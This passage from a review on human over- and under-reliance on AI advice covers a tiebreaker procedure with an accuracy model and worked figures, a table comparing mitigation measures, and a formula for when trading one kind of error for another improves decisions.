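Berger and colleagues also give a simple model of the procedure, which assumes that everyone's errors are independent. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *p*, then:

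accuracy = *h* × *p* + *h*² × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *h*) × *p* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker sides with the AI.

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time, slightly better than the AI alone. If people are right only 55% of the time, the procedure is right 69.9% of the time, and the organisation would do better to follow the AI. The procedure does at least as well as this AI only if people are right at least two-thirds of the time. In the one dataset where the procedure did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations, people were trying to spot fake hotel reviews and were right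 51% of the time.

The main drawback is that a second person has to spend time breaking ties. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to the most experienced staff, since a strong tiebreaker improved weaker colleagues' results by far more than a weak tiebreaker lowered anyone's results.

Nobody in these datasets acted as a tiebreaker. In a real workplace, people asked for a second opinion on a case will know that someone disagreed with the AI. If they can guess which answer is the AI's, automation bias could return. The procedure also suits choices between fixed options better than open discussion. For numerical forecasts, a group can keep its members' judgments independent in a similar way by averaging their unaided estimates and including the AI's estimate once.

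### Comparing the measures

Most of these measures reduce one kind of error and increase another. The table compares their effects, using results from studies of groups where available.

| Measure | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person moderates instead of the AI | Untested | Untested | May lose help with sharing information |
| AI analyses instead of recommending | Lower with a weak AI | Higher with a strong AI | Less accurate decisions if the AI is good |
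| AI devil's advocate against AI advice | No significant change | No significant change | Longer, less pleasant discussions |
| Answering first | Lower among trainee teachers | Possibly higher | Time, and attachment to first answers |
| Forced checks | Lower than with explanations | Unclear | People like and trust the system less |
| Partial explanations | Lower on checkable tasks | Unclear | More work for the user |
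| Separate answers with a tiebreaker | Higher | Lower | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases |

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a measure lowers over-reliance by *x* percentage points and raises under-reliance by *y* points, on questions with two possible answers. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the measure prevents (1 − *a*) × *x* errors per 100 cases and causes *a* × *y*. It improves accuracy only if:

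*a* < *x* / (*x* + *y*)

If all errors are equally serious, a measure that raises people's rejection of right and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points helps only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a measure must lower over-reliance by more than nine points for every point it adds to under-reliance. If following a wrong recommendation did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, lowering over-reliance by slightly more than nine-tenths of a point would be enough.

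How much people should trust an AI depends on its accuracy on the case at hand, which can differ greatly from its average. RiskComp was right on 62.5% of the familiar cases and 37.5% of the unfamiliar ones, so doubting it indiscriminately would have made groups less accurate on familiar cases and more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The interactive devil's advocate seemed to help mainly on the familiar cases. If that gain was real, the advocate must have done more than make people doubt RiskComp, perhaps leading them to examine the defendant's record more carefully.
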